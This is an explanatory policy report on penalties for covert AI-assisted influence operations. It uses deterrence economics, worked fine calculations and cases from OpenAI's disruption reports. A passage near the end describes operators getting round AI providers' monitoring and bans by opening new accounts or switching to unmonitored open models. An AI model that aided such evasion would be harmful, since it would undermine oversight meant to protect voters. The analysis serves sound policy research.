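# Why flat penalties fail to deter well-resourced actors who use AI for influence operations

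## What are AI influence operations, and what penalties do their operators face?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift a public's opinions or votes by covert or deceptive means. Usually the sponsor is hidden, as when a government publishes through an invented think tank or a party pays for accounts that pose as ordinary voters. An AI influence operation uses AI systems, mostly chatbots and image generators, for some of the work. States, parties and companies have all run influence operations. Many of the laws against them, and against deceptive political advertising more widely, cap fines at a fixed amount that is often tiny compared with the payer's budget.

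OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, bans users it links to such operations and publishes reports on the cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives a similar definition, "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal their identity or intentions, and describes an example. ChatGPT users very probably based in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with a street address in Israel and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. They used the chatbot to write social media posts and comments, make channel logos and summarize the channels' activity in Russian. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. Most of the posts drew few views, though the associated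 Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

AI did a modest share of the work, which seems to be the normal pattern. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's February round-up, describes operators who also typically combined AI with other tools. It was less clear who was behind the operation. A few real people in Israel may have represented the Burke Institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not tell how, if at all, they were connected to the users in Russia. A company can close an account on strong suspicion, but a court needs more evidence. Penalties therefore depend heavily on attribution, which means establishing who is behind an operation to the standard that a given sanction requires.

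Many political uses of AI fall outside the definition. *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World* (Calabrese and Müller, 2025) describes how people in the United States, Japan and Pakistan used AI tools during the 2024 elections to translate political speeches or get voters to the polls. This is ordinary campaigning and doesn't require anyone to hide or lie.

Undisclosed AI in political advertising differs from a covert influence operation in that the sponsor may well put its name on the advert. The breach is leaving off a label that tells viewers a voice or face is synthetic. More than 30 US states had passed some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), while federal law did not regulate such adverts. Omitting a label is a much less serious wrong than running a network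 of invented voters, but a campaign that fabricates a recording of its opponent to fool voters is deceiving them whether or not it signs the advert. In this report, "operator" therefore means whoever runs or pays for an influence operation or a deceptive campaign, whether a state, a party, a firm or an individual.

### Who the operators are and what they want

States that run influence operations mostly want to change policy abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) announced bans on Russian and Iranian accounts. The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the group mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and that some of its activity looked like an attempt to sway domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The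 centre's local staff did genuine research and apparently did not know whom they worked for. Chinese aims can be narrower. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes one cluster of accounts that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for rising household electricity bills.

The Russian accounts in the October coverage mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), which suggests the operators were staff working on someone else's budget. A fine on one of them would barely reduce that budget. The campaigns that got false stories into established news outlets seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, so cheap AI text probably doesn't explain their wider reach.

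State operations can also be very large. OpenAI judged from its evidence that one Chinese law enforcement effort to suppress dissent was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Private companies with ties to a state may do similar work. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* covers leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology firm that offered networks of AI personas. It also covers a Kremlin-backed bot farm that the US Justice Department broke up in 2024.

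Some operators are parties, candidates' campaigns or outside groups that spend money to help them win office. In Venezuela's 2024 election, some of the disinformation campaigns came from the incumbent's party, and the methods included paid troll accounts and fabricated websites that smeared opponents and journalists. Calabrese and Müller caution that the disinformation may not have moved many votes, since the opposition produced evidence that its candidate had won by a large margin. In the United States, according to The Regulatory Review, the Federal Election Commission's power over misrepresentation covers candidates and their agents but not political action committees, which are outside groups that raise and spend money on elections.

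Two kinds of profit-seeking firms are involved in influence operations. Influence-for-hire companies sell operations to clients, and both the company and the client are operators. In May 2024, for instance, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company that had produced posts about the war in Gaza and the Indian election. Social media platforms earn money from advertising and attention. They normally neither run nor pay for the operations they carry, so they are not operators in the strict sense. Legislators fine them anyway because they have addresses, assets and some control over what spreads. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to elections. After Romania cancelled its presidential election in late 2024, Calabrese and Müller faulted the platforms involved for putting too little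 effort into those assessments.

### The forms a penalty can take

Penalties for all this differ mainly in what makes them grow.

- A flat penalty is a fine fixed in money, or capped at a fixed sum, whatever the operator's resources or the scale of the operation. Texas, for example, makes it a misdemeanour to publish a deceptive deepfake video shortly before an election, with a maximum fine of $4,000.
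- A per-violation penalty is a fixed fine multiplied by the number of breaches counted. The Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance in the UK, can charge up to £20,000 for each offence.
- A scaled penalty is a fine set as a share of a base such as turnover, income or campaign spending. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, in *An opportunity to reform election finance* (2021), proposed a British maximum of 4% of a campaign's total spend or £500,000, whichever is higher.
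- A non-monetary penalty costs the operator something other than money, such as liberty or access. Most US states with deepfake laws let a candidate sue to force an advert offline, and a few can send the offender to prison.

These types of penalty overlap in practice. A per-violation penalty grows with the size of an operation only if the law counts each advert, post or day as a separate breach. If a party leaves a thousand adverts out of one false spending return, and the law treats the return as the offence, the party faces one fine of up to £20,000, the same maximum as for leaving out ten, so the penalty is in effect flat. The Committee's proposal is also a hybrid. Its scaled part, 4% of spending, would exceed the fixed cap of £500,000 only for campaigns that spent more than £12.5 million, and every smaller campaign would face the fixed cap.

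### How the maximum fines compare with operators' money

How heavy a maximum fine is depends on who would pay it. British parties are a convenient case because they publish accounts. Labour, the governing party, had a total income of £44.6 million in 2025, and Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, had £31.9 million, according to Byline Times' *Reform UK Accounts Raise Fresh Questions About Origins of Richard Tice Donations* (2026). Other actors' resources have to be gauged more roughly, from what one Senate campaign raised, what one alleged operation cost, and what one platform company earned in a year.

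| Law or rule | Maximum fine | Whose money, and how much | Fine as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas ban on deceptive deepfake videos before an election | $4,000, plus up to a year in jail | Colin Allred's 2024 US Senate campaign in Texas: more than $80m raised | about 0.005% |
| UK Electoral Commission, current cap | £20,000 per offence | Labour, £44.6m, and Reform UK, £31.9m (income in 2025) | 0.04% and 0.06% |
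| UK Electoral Commission, planned cap | £500,000 per offence | the same two parties | 1.1% and 1.6% |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | $250,000 for an individual, plus up to five years in prison | nearly $10m that two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT allegedly sent to a Tennessee media company (2024 indictment) | about 2.5% |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Meta, owner of Facebook and Instagram: about $201bn in revenue in 2025 | 6%, or about $12bn |

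Allred's campaign, the two British parties and Meta are included only to show scale. The RT case is the only entry in which prosecutors allege an offence under the law in question. The $10 million is the cost of that one operation, a small fraction of what the Russian state could spend.

The shares are also not strictly comparable. Party income in 2025 understates what a party can raise when it needs to, because 2025 had no general election and Labour's income had almost halved from the year before. Parties can also raise money quickly. Geoghegan's *Donations cap time?* (2026) reports from Electoral Commission data that two donors gave Reform UK £72 million between them in the third quarter of 2026. The planned £500,000 would be 0.7% of that sum. Reform is the extreme case, but donations to British parties are concentrated overall. Transparency International UK's *Just seven donors account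 for 74% of party donations this year* (2026) reports that seven donors supplied 74% of private donations to British parties in the first nine months of 2026.

The UK government plans to raise the maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. Its policy paper, *Representation of the People Bill 2026* (2026), acknowledges that larger parties can regard the current maximum as a "cost of doing business" and promises the increase through secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under an Act. Picton and Hawley's *Loose ends* (2026) notes that the bill was still at committee stage in the House of Lords in late November. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption argues in *Credible Deterrence* (2026) that the new maximum is also too low. It calculates that £500,000 would have equalled 1.7% of Labour's spending on the last general election campaign and 2.1% of the Conservatives'. It adds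 that most other British regulators can impose unlimited fines, multi-million-pound fines or fines based on a share of turnover.

Only the European rule in the table scales with the payer's turnover, and fines so far have been well below its maximum. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest fine yet under the Digital Services Act is the €550 million that the European Commission imposed on the shopping site AliExpress in July 2026, in a case about counterfeit and unsafe goods. X, a platform much closer to politics, was fined €120 million in late 2025 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). Both fines are large, but they are far below 6% of Meta's turnover.

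A flat fine that deters a small operator can fail to deter a large one. A £20,000 fine would bankrupt a local campaign group with an income of £15,000 a year, so its treasurer will read the rules carefully. Labour, at its 2025 income, takes in that much in about four hours. A larger flat fine would do more to deter Labour but would be even harsher on the local group, which is why the government's plan includes safeguards for smaller parties.

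Wealth is only part of the explanation, though. A party that stood to gain £5,000 from a breach would be foolish to risk a £20,000 fine, however rich it was. Flat fines fail to deter large operators chiefly because those operators stand to gain more, such as a parliamentary majority or a change in another country's policy on Ukraine, while the fine stays the same. Publicity may deter a party that must face voters more than the fine does, but a foreign intelligence service has no voters to face. An operator also pays the fine only if someone identifies it, proves the case and collects the money, so it should consider the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Whether a fixed maximum, discounted in this way, still exceeds what the operator hopes to gain depends on the operator and the size of the operation.

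## How does a penalty deter, and when does a flat one stop working?

Economists mostly reason about penalties with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968 and later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In this model, a person offends if they expect more utility from the offence than from using the same time and resources another way. On this view, criminals have ordinary motives but face different benefits and costs from other people.

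Let Y be what the offender gets from the offence, F the fine, and p the probability of having to pay it. The offender's expected utility is pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts money into utility. Becker lets Y include psychic income as well as money, so it can include an election victory or a change of policy if we assign that a monetary value. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, the expression reduces to Y − pF. If Y counts only the gain over the best legal alternative, such an offender will offend when Y exceeds pF, the expected penalty.

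A risk-neutral offender cares only about the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A $2 million fine that half of all offenders pay therefore deters as much as a $10 million fine that one in ten pays. Becker concluded that, because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Once the fine reaches a legal maximum, the authorities can raise the expected penalty only by making more operators pay, which is more expensive.

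Offenders may not weigh the probability of punishment and the size of the fine equally. Becker cites estimates for seven US felonies in which the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the punishment did. In his model, this means that the offenders were, on balance, inclined to take risks. The evidence is old and concerns crimes like burglary, but if influence operators have the same inclination, a large fine that they rarely pay will deter them less than the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it suggests.

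If every offender paid, a fine equal to the harm would be enough, because anyone who gained less than the harm they caused would stop. When some offenders escape, the fine has to be larger. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this to the extra sums that US courts sometimes award on top of a victim's losses. They argue that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The resulting multiplier rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of paying. If an operation does $3 million of harm and its operator has a one-in-five chance of paying, the fine should be $15 million.

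The multiplier rule leaves out the offender's gain by design. An operator that expected to gain $4 million from that operation would still go ahead, since its expected penalty is only $3 million. Under Becker's theory, this is the right outcome because the gain is larger than the harm. That makes sense for a factory that pollutes a little while making something useful. It is much harder to accept for a deceptive campaign, where the operator's gain is often an outcome that voters would have rejected had they known who was talking to them. George Stigler raised a similar objection in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published 1970), doubting that society sets any positive value on what a criminal gets out of murder or arson.

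If the operator's gain is given no weight, the aim is to stop the operation altogether, and the fine has to exceed the *gain* divided by the probability of paying. Becker's theory gives the same answer wherever the harm always exceeds the gain. Both harm and gain are hard to measure, but the gain is probably easier to bound. An operator that spends $10 million on a campaign presumably expects at least $10 million worth of results, whereas it is very hard to put a dollar value on the harm from a shift in Argentine opinion about Ukraine.

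### A worked example

A small model shows how the pieces fit together. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no real operation. In thousands of dollars, an operator that sends s thousand messages earns

200√s − cs − pF

The first term is what the messages are worth to the operator. The square root makes each extra message worth less than the last, since the people easiest to persuade have already seen several. The second term is the cost of making and placing the messages, at c per thousand. The third is the expected penalty.

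If c = 10, each message costs $10, which might be about right when people write the posts by hand and look after the accounts that carry them. The first 10,000 messages are then worth about $632,000 and cost $100,000. Going from 90,000 messages to 100,000 adds about $103,000 of value for another $100,000, and any further batch costs more than it brings in. The best scale is therefore s = 100, or 100,000 messages, where the value of the next thousand, 100/√s, equals their cost of 10. At that scale the messages are worth $2 million and cost $1 million, so the operator nets $1 million, or 1,000 in the model's units.

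To deter this operator, the expected penalty pF (the probability of being fined times the size of the fine) must exceed its $1 million gain. If p = 0.2, the fine must be above $5 million. If the law caps the fine at $500,000, the expected penalty is $100,000, a tenth of what is needed. Better enforcement alone would not deter the operator, because even if it were fined every time, it would still come out $500,000 ahead.

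A second operator values the result twice as much, so its messages are worth 400√s. Its best scale is 400,000 messages, which are worth $8 million and cost $4 million. It nets $4 million, so deterring it takes a fine above $20 million. Doubling the stakes quadruples the necessary fine because each message becomes more profitable and more messages become worth sending. AI also raises the net gain by making messages cheaper. A flat fine of $6 million would stop the first operator but leave the second $2.8 million ahead on average. A flat fine therefore tends to deter the operators with the least at stake, who would also have run the smallest campaigns.

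### Why a flat fine gives no reason to do less

In the model, a flat fine too small to stop an operation doesn't shrink it either. Suppose the fine is $1.25 million, so the expected penalty at p = 0.2 is $250,000. That penalty is the same whether the operator sends a thousand messages or a million, so the fine doesn't change the best scale. The operator still sends 100,000 messages, for an expected net gain of $750,000. Halving the campaign would leave the expected penalty unchanged and reduce the net gain to about $664,000.

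A flat penalty lacks marginal deterrence, the extent to which doing more of an offence adds to the expected penalty. Stigler's example is a thief who faces the loss of a hand for taking five dollars and so "had just as well take $5,000". To avoid this, he argues, the expected penalty must rise with the size of the offence at least as fast as the expected gain does. Marginal deterrence has since become a standard part of the theory, and Polinsky and Shavell's (2000) survey of the field, *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, covers it.

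A per-violation penalty can supply it if the law counts each message as a breach. At p = 0.2, a fine of $50 a message adds $10 to the expected cost of each message, raising it to $20. The most profitable scale falls from 100,000 messages to 25,000, and the operator nets $500,000. If it has to pay, it owes 25,000 × $50 = $1.25 million, the same as the flat fine in the previous example, but the public sees a quarter as many messages.

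In this model, a per-message fine that starts at zero shrinks the operation but never ends it, because the first few messages are always worth more than they cost. A flat fine ends the operation if it is above the threshold and otherwise doesn't change its scale. A law could combine the two fines. Once the $50 charge has cut the net gain to $500,000, an additional fixed fine of just over $2.5 million would stop the operator, compared with just over $5 million for a fixed fine on its own.

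Marginal deterrence is also a reason not to impose the same very heavy fine for every breach. Stigler points out that if the law executes people for minor assaults as well as for murders, it does nothing to discourage an assailant from going on to murder. Suppose a campaign owed $5 million for leaving the AI label off one advert and the same $5 million for running thousands of fake voters. Once it had left off a label, it would face no further fine for the fake voters.

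The model probably overstates the problem by holding p fixed. Larger operations are presumably easier to notice, and Stigler expects the state to pursue larger offences more tenaciously. If so, even a flat fine costs more in expectation as the operation grows. If the probability of paying rose evenly with scale, from zero to 0.2 at 100,000 messages, a flat fine of $1.25 million would cut the best scale to 64,000 messages. This effect is smaller than that of the per-message fine, and it depends on investigators catching large operations more often.

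Stigler also points out that repeating an offence raises the chance of being convicted at least once. If the chance of conviction is p for one offence, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, someone who runs five separate operations has about a 67% chance of being convicted at least once. Offenders therefore have an incentive to make a few very large attempts. A flat fine for each operation strengthens this incentive, since one campaign of 100,000 messages risks a single fine while ten campaigns of 10,000 risk ten. An operator might still prefer several small campaigns if they were much harder to detect.

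### When the operator's wealth matters

Wealth alone does not weaken a correctly set fine against a profit-seeker who can pay it. The expression 200√s − cs − pF has no term for the operator's wealth, and the earlier case of the £5,000 breach showed that being able to afford a fine isn't a reason to risk one. Suppose a company with $2 million in the bank and a company with $2 billion could each gain $1 million from an operation. If both can pay a $6 million fine and p = 0.2, each loses $200,000 on average by going ahead, so an owner who wants profit will decline in both cases. Influence-for-hire companies may well be profit-seekers of this kind.

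Large organisations often have more at stake, and they can also pay for a campaign at its full profitable scale. In the model, an operator with only $100,000 to spend can send 10,000 messages and nets about $532,000, so a fine above roughly $2.7 million would deter it, assuming it could pay. An operator that can spend the full $1 million nets nearly twice as much, so deterring it takes nearly twice the fine.

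A dollar also matters less to people who have more of them. For a profit-seeker this mostly cancels out, because the gain and the fine are both in dollars and a rich owner cares less about both. It does not cancel out when the operator wants votes or a policy. Suppose the political result gives the operator B√s in satisfaction, and each dollar spent or lost reduces satisfaction by λ. The operator then maximises B√s − λ(cs + pF). Dividing by λ converts this to dollars, giving (B/λ)√s − cs − pF, which is the running model with B/λ in place of 200. If a second operator cares just as much about the result but loses half as much satisfaction per dollar, the 200 becomes 400, and the fine needed rises from $5 million to $20 million.

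| Operator | Best scale it can afford | Net gain before any penalty | Fine needed at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values messages at 200√s, has only $100,000 to spend | 10,000 messages | about $0.53m | above about $2.7m |
| Values messages at 200√s, can fund the full campaign | 100,000 messages | $1m | above $5m |
| Values messages at 400√s, through higher stakes or a lower value on each dollar | 400,000 messages | $4m | above $20m |

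Without a legal maximum, a court could in principle set each operator's fine above the threshold needed to deter it. A cap of $5.5 million would allow a large enough fine for the first two operators, if they could pay it, but not for the third. Under a cap, whether a fine can deter an operator therefore depends on the operator's resources.

Becker thought that fines should depend on harm and not directly on the offender's income. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who anticipated much of this theory, disagreed, and Becker quotes him: "Pecuniary punishments should always be regulated by the fortune of the offender". Harm seems a poor reason to fine the rich more for identical conduct. In *Income-Based Fines*, Payne and Kaila studied Finnish speeding penalties, which rise with the driver's income. They found that the marginal costs of speeding fall as the offender's income rises, and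 they rejected harm as a rationale for the Finnish system.

Based on the model, I think the political case is different in two ways. A richer operator may well do more harm, because money buys reach, and it may take a larger fine to stop it.

### Operators who cannot pay

Raising a fine adds no deterrence once the fine exceeds what the operator owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. This person is judgment-proof, meaning that their reachable assets don't cover what they owe. Shavell derives that judgment-proof people take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full losses, and are less careful than they should be when they do. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions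 in losses, and then spend too little on safety.

The small operator from the table shows how this undermines deterrence. Deterring it would take a fine above $2.7 million. It spent its $100,000 on the campaign, so even if the results arrived as cash, the state could seize only about $632,000. At p = 0.2 the expected penalty is then about $126,000, against a net gain of $532,000. Raising the fine to $27 million would change nothing. The authorities would have to collect about 84% of the time to make the campaign unprofitable on average. If the payoff is political rather than cash, there may be nothing to collect.

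Wealthy operators can put themselves in the same position. A sponsor can pay for a campaign through a new company that holds almost no money, so any fine falls on that company. A foreign agency with billions can still be effectively judgment-proof if its assets are in a country that won't enforce the fine. For these operators, whether a court can reach the sponsor matters far more than whether the legal maximum is $500,000 or $50 million.

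Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a party owes nothing if it took proper care, than under strict liability, where care only lowers the chance of having to pay. A negligence rule therefore gives even a party with modest assets a strong reason to comply. Labelling laws resemble negligence rules, since a campaign that labels its synthetic adverts owes no fine for them. A small campaign that could never pay the full fine may therefore still add the label, as long as labelling costs less than the expected loss of its assets. This doesn't help much against covert operations, because disclosing the sponsor would usually defeat their purpose.

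### Evidence from nurseries and speeding tickets

The model assumes that people know what the fine is and treat it purely as a cost. Two studies of ordinary fines suggest that both assumptions can be wrong.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private nurseries in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks they only counted late pickups. At the start of week five, six randomly chosen nurseries announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other four carried on as before. At the start of week 17, the six nurseries removed the fine without explanation.

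The six nurseries averaged 8 late collections a week before the fine and about 16 during it. In the four weeks after they withdrew the fine, the average was nearly 19. The comparison nurseries stayed between 8 and 10 throughout.

Becker's rule can explain why a fine fails to deter. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so collecting a child late for a 10-shekel fine was fairly cheap. But the rule doesn't explain why a fine would double lateness, or why the increase would persist after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The nurseries' contracts did not mention lateness, so parents could reasonably worry that the manager might eventually do something serious, such as excluding the child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the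 worst that could happen. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, which they tried not to abuse, and the fine turned the favour into a service they could buy.

It isn't clear how general the result is. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, 2020) put a version of the nursery problem to survey respondents and found the conventional result, that fines deterred lateness and behaviour returned to its starting point once the fines were gone. They caution that a survey is not a field experiment. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

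The information explanation seems to carry over best to political actors. A party's lawyers may be unsure whether an undisclosed AI campaign would lead to a small fine, a criminal investigation or a ruined reputation. If the first serious case ends in a £20,000 fine, every party learns roughly what to expect, and that expectation may be hard to change later. The norm explanation plausibly applies to domestic campaigns that feel some obligation to the regulator or to voters, but it has little bearing on a foreign intelligence service, which presumably never felt any. The largest difference is that a covert operator has a fair chance of going undetected and paying nothing, whereas late parents could be sure the teacher would notice.

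The Finnish study concerns speeding fines, which change from flat to income-based at a particular speed. Drivers who exceed the limit by up to 20 km/h pay a fixed €140 to €200. Above that, the police charge "day-fines", usually 10 to 12 just past the threshold. Each day-fine is the driver's net monthly income minus €255, divided by 60, with €3 off for each dependant. The law sets no upper limit. In 2019 the police fined Rasmus Ristolainen, a professional ice hockey player, €120,680.

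Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, linked tickets from Finnish speed cameras to the drivers' tax records. If drivers knew the schedule and followed Becker's rule, many would slow down to just under the threshold, and recorded speeds would bunch there. Kaila found no bunching, even among the top quarter of earners, whose fine jumped by about €500. An earlier study that Kaila cites did find bunching below the steps in Germany, where they are the same for every driver and don't change. Most likely, Finnish drivers don't know, or don't keep in mind, a schedule this complicated.

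Drivers did respond after they received a large fine. Kaila compared drivers whom cameras caught just above the threshold with drivers caught just below it. The two groups were very similar, except that the first paid €204 more on average. Among those just below, 13.7% committed another traffic offence within six months. The larger fine lowered that by 2.2 percentage points, or roughly 15%. After 12 months the estimated difference had shrunk to 1.1 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

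The size of the jump, and of the response, depended on income. Kaila also calculated that a flat increase would have to be €215 to prevent the same amount of reoffending overall as the income-based one.

| Net monthly income (quarter of drivers) | Income-based increase in the fine | Change in reoffending within six months | Predicted change with a flat €215 increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| About €1,000 (lowest) | €52 | +0.1 points | +0.5 points |
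| About €1,950 | €103 | −2.4 points | −5.0 points |
| About €2,600 | €187 | −2.8 points | −3.2 points |
| About €4,750 (highest) | €499 | −4.5 points | −1.9 points |

Each extra €100 cut reoffending by about 0.9 points in the highest-earning quarter and 2.3 points in the second, which fits the idea that a given sum matters less to richer people. The estimates for individual quarters are imprecise, though, and the one for the lowest earners is close to zero. Overall, the flat system deters as much as the income-based one because it deters middle earners more and high earners less, but it is much harder on the poor. Just over the threshold, the full flat fine would take 41% of a month's income from the lowest quarter and 9% from the highest, compared with 25% and 15% under the current income-based system.

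Party treasurers and company lawyers read penalty schedules as part of their job, so they are less likely than the drivers in Kaila's study to overlook a threshold. A volunteer who makes a deepfake at home is probably more like the drivers, and for such people a simple rule may deter better than a finely graded one. Drivers who had paid a large fine reoffended less for some months, but this effect seems less likely to carry over to operators, because elections are usually years apart and the staff of a party or state agency don't pay its fines out of their own pockets. A covert operator might also react to a fine by hiding better. Kaila could not test directly whether drivers learned to avoid the cameras, though drivers on both sides of the threshold faced the same cameras.

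Kaila also compared municipalities by the number of speeding tickets police issued per car-owning resident. The size of the fine appeared to matter most where enforcement was moderate, and less where it was heavy or light. These estimates are also imprecise, but the pattern is what one would expect if drivers respond to the expected penalty. Where police rarely issue tickets, doubling the fine adds little to that penalty.

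## What does cheaper AI do to the penalty needed?

In the running model, making and placing a thousand messages costs c = 10, or $10 a message. Suppose AI cuts that to c = 2. The operator adds messages until the next thousand is worth only what it costs, which now happens when 100/√s = 2, so s = 2,500 and it sends 2.5 million messages instead of 100,000. They are worth $10 million and cost $5 million, so the net gain rises from $1 million to $5 million. At p = 0.2, a fine must exceed $25 million to deter this operator, up from $5 million.

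The same steps work for any cost per message, c. The best scale solves 100/√s = c, so s = 10,000/c². At that scale the messages are worth 20,000/c and cost 10,000/c, leaving a net gain of 10,000/c before any penalty. The fine must therefore exceed 10,000/(cp), so dividing c by five multiplies the necessary fine by five.

A small fall in cost can be enough to stop a flat fine from deterring an operator. A $6 million fine deterred this operator at c = 10, because the expected penalty of $1.2 million was larger than the $1 million gain. Once c drops below about 8.3, the gain exceeds $1.2 million and the operation is profitable again. Under a $500,000 cap, the expected penalty is only a tenth of the gain at c = 10 and a fiftieth at c = 2.

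Sending the original 100,000 messages more cheaply saves the operator only $800,000. The other $3.2 million of extra gain comes from messages that weren't worth sending at $10 each, so the result depends a lot on how quickly extra messages lose their value. The square root is a guess, and if value rose with the cube root of s instead, the same cut in cost would multiply the net gain by about 2.2 rather than 5. The $800,000 saving doesn't depend on the guess, because the operator can always keep sending 100,000 messages. So the necessary fine would rise from $5 million to at least $9 million.

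Reaching the new best scale takes $5 million instead of $1 million, and many operators don't have that much. But operators with smaller budgets also gain. The operator with $100,000 could afford 10,000 messages at the old cost and netted about $532,000. At c = 2, it can afford 50,000 messages and nets about $1.3 million, more than the fully funded operator made before. Deterring it now takes a fine above about $6.6 million, up from $2.7 million.

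To hold the operation at 100,000 messages, the law would have to replace the cost that AI removed. The operator stops at s = 100 only if each further message costs it $10 in total. With c = 2, the operator itself pays $2 a message, so the expected penalty must supply the other $8, which requires a fine of $40 a message at p = 0.2. The operator would still net $1 million, but the public would see no more messages than before AI became cheaper. Stopping the operation altogether would take an additional fixed fine of just over $5 million.

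The per-message fine also never needs to exceed $50, which would bring the expected cost of each message back to $10 even if AI made messages free. The flat fine needed, 10,000/(cp), grows without limit as c approaches zero. But a per-message fine works only if someone counts the messages and the operator can pay the total.

### Operators who could not afford to take part before

Cheaper messages also let in new operators. Suppose that nobody notices a campaign of fewer than 10,000 messages. At $10 per message, the smallest campaign worth running costs $100,000. At $2 it costs $20,000, which a local group might have. If that group values the result as much as the first operator does, its messages are worth about $632,000 and it nets $612,000.

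A fine above $3.1 million would in theory deter this group, but it has no assets a court could collect, so raising the legal maximum would not deter it. Cheaper AI probably adds more operators like this group than rich ones.

New entrants can also weaken deterrence of other operators. If an authority can collect fines in 20 cases a year and 100 operators are active, p is 0.2. If the number of operators doubles but the authority's staff stays the same, p falls to 0.1, and the fine needed to deter the first operator at c = 2 rises from $25 million to $50 million.

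The evidence on entry is mostly expert opinion. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes an investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, who thinks AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell disinformation services. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI persuasion, estimates that engaging a whole town of up to 50,000 people in debate would cost on the order of $50, so small groups could afford to target local council races. That estimate assumes that every resident can be approached online, and it leaves out the cost of getting them to reply, which is nearly all of the total.

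### An early estimate of the savings

The fall from 10 to 2 is an assumption. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate the real saving, made when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most powerful model. It covers only the cost of writing short social media posts.

Musser took pay rates and posting quotas from press reports about Russian propaganda outfits, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. Averaged over those ranges, a handwritten post costs about 44 cents. With AI, a person reviews drafts instead of writing them. Musser assumed that reviewing was 2 to 10 times faster than writing, and that running the model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents a draft. Because these figures were uncertain, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values and looked at the spread of results.

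AI saves money when the reviewer's gain in speed outweighs the drafts that have to be thrown away. If someone can review five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, AI pays as long as more than about one draft in five is usable. Across all the combinations, the average break-even point was only one usable draft in four, with 95% of results between 12% and 51%. A model that produced usable text three quarters of the time would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, or roughly two thirds of the cost of writing them, though the estimate ranges widely, from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Real campaigns have reached this size. Musser calculated from Twitter's data that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million inauthentic tweets.

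Musser also asked whether companies that sell access to AI models could raise these costs by monitoring for propaganda and closing the accounts responsible. A banned operator can open another account, which Musser assumed would take a worker between half an hour and two hours and cost $6.84 on average. If the operator had no other model to use, good enough monitoring could raise the cost of a 10-million-post campaign by up to about $3.5 million, at which point using AI would be no cheaper than writing the posts by hand.

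But operators can also download an open model, one whose files are public, and run it where no company can monitor them. They will switch to it once monitoring costs them more than using a slightly worse model would. If the open model performs 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of the campaign, or 2.5 cents a post.

Open models may have closed that gap for some kinds of persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) started with a small open model whose conversations moved people's political opinions by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They added a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at every turn. The effect rose to about 9 points, matching that of GPT-4o, a much bigger commercial model. If the open alternative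 is just as good, monitoring adds nothing to the operator's costs in Musser's model, though it can still produce evidence about who the operator is.

### What has happened to the cost of writing

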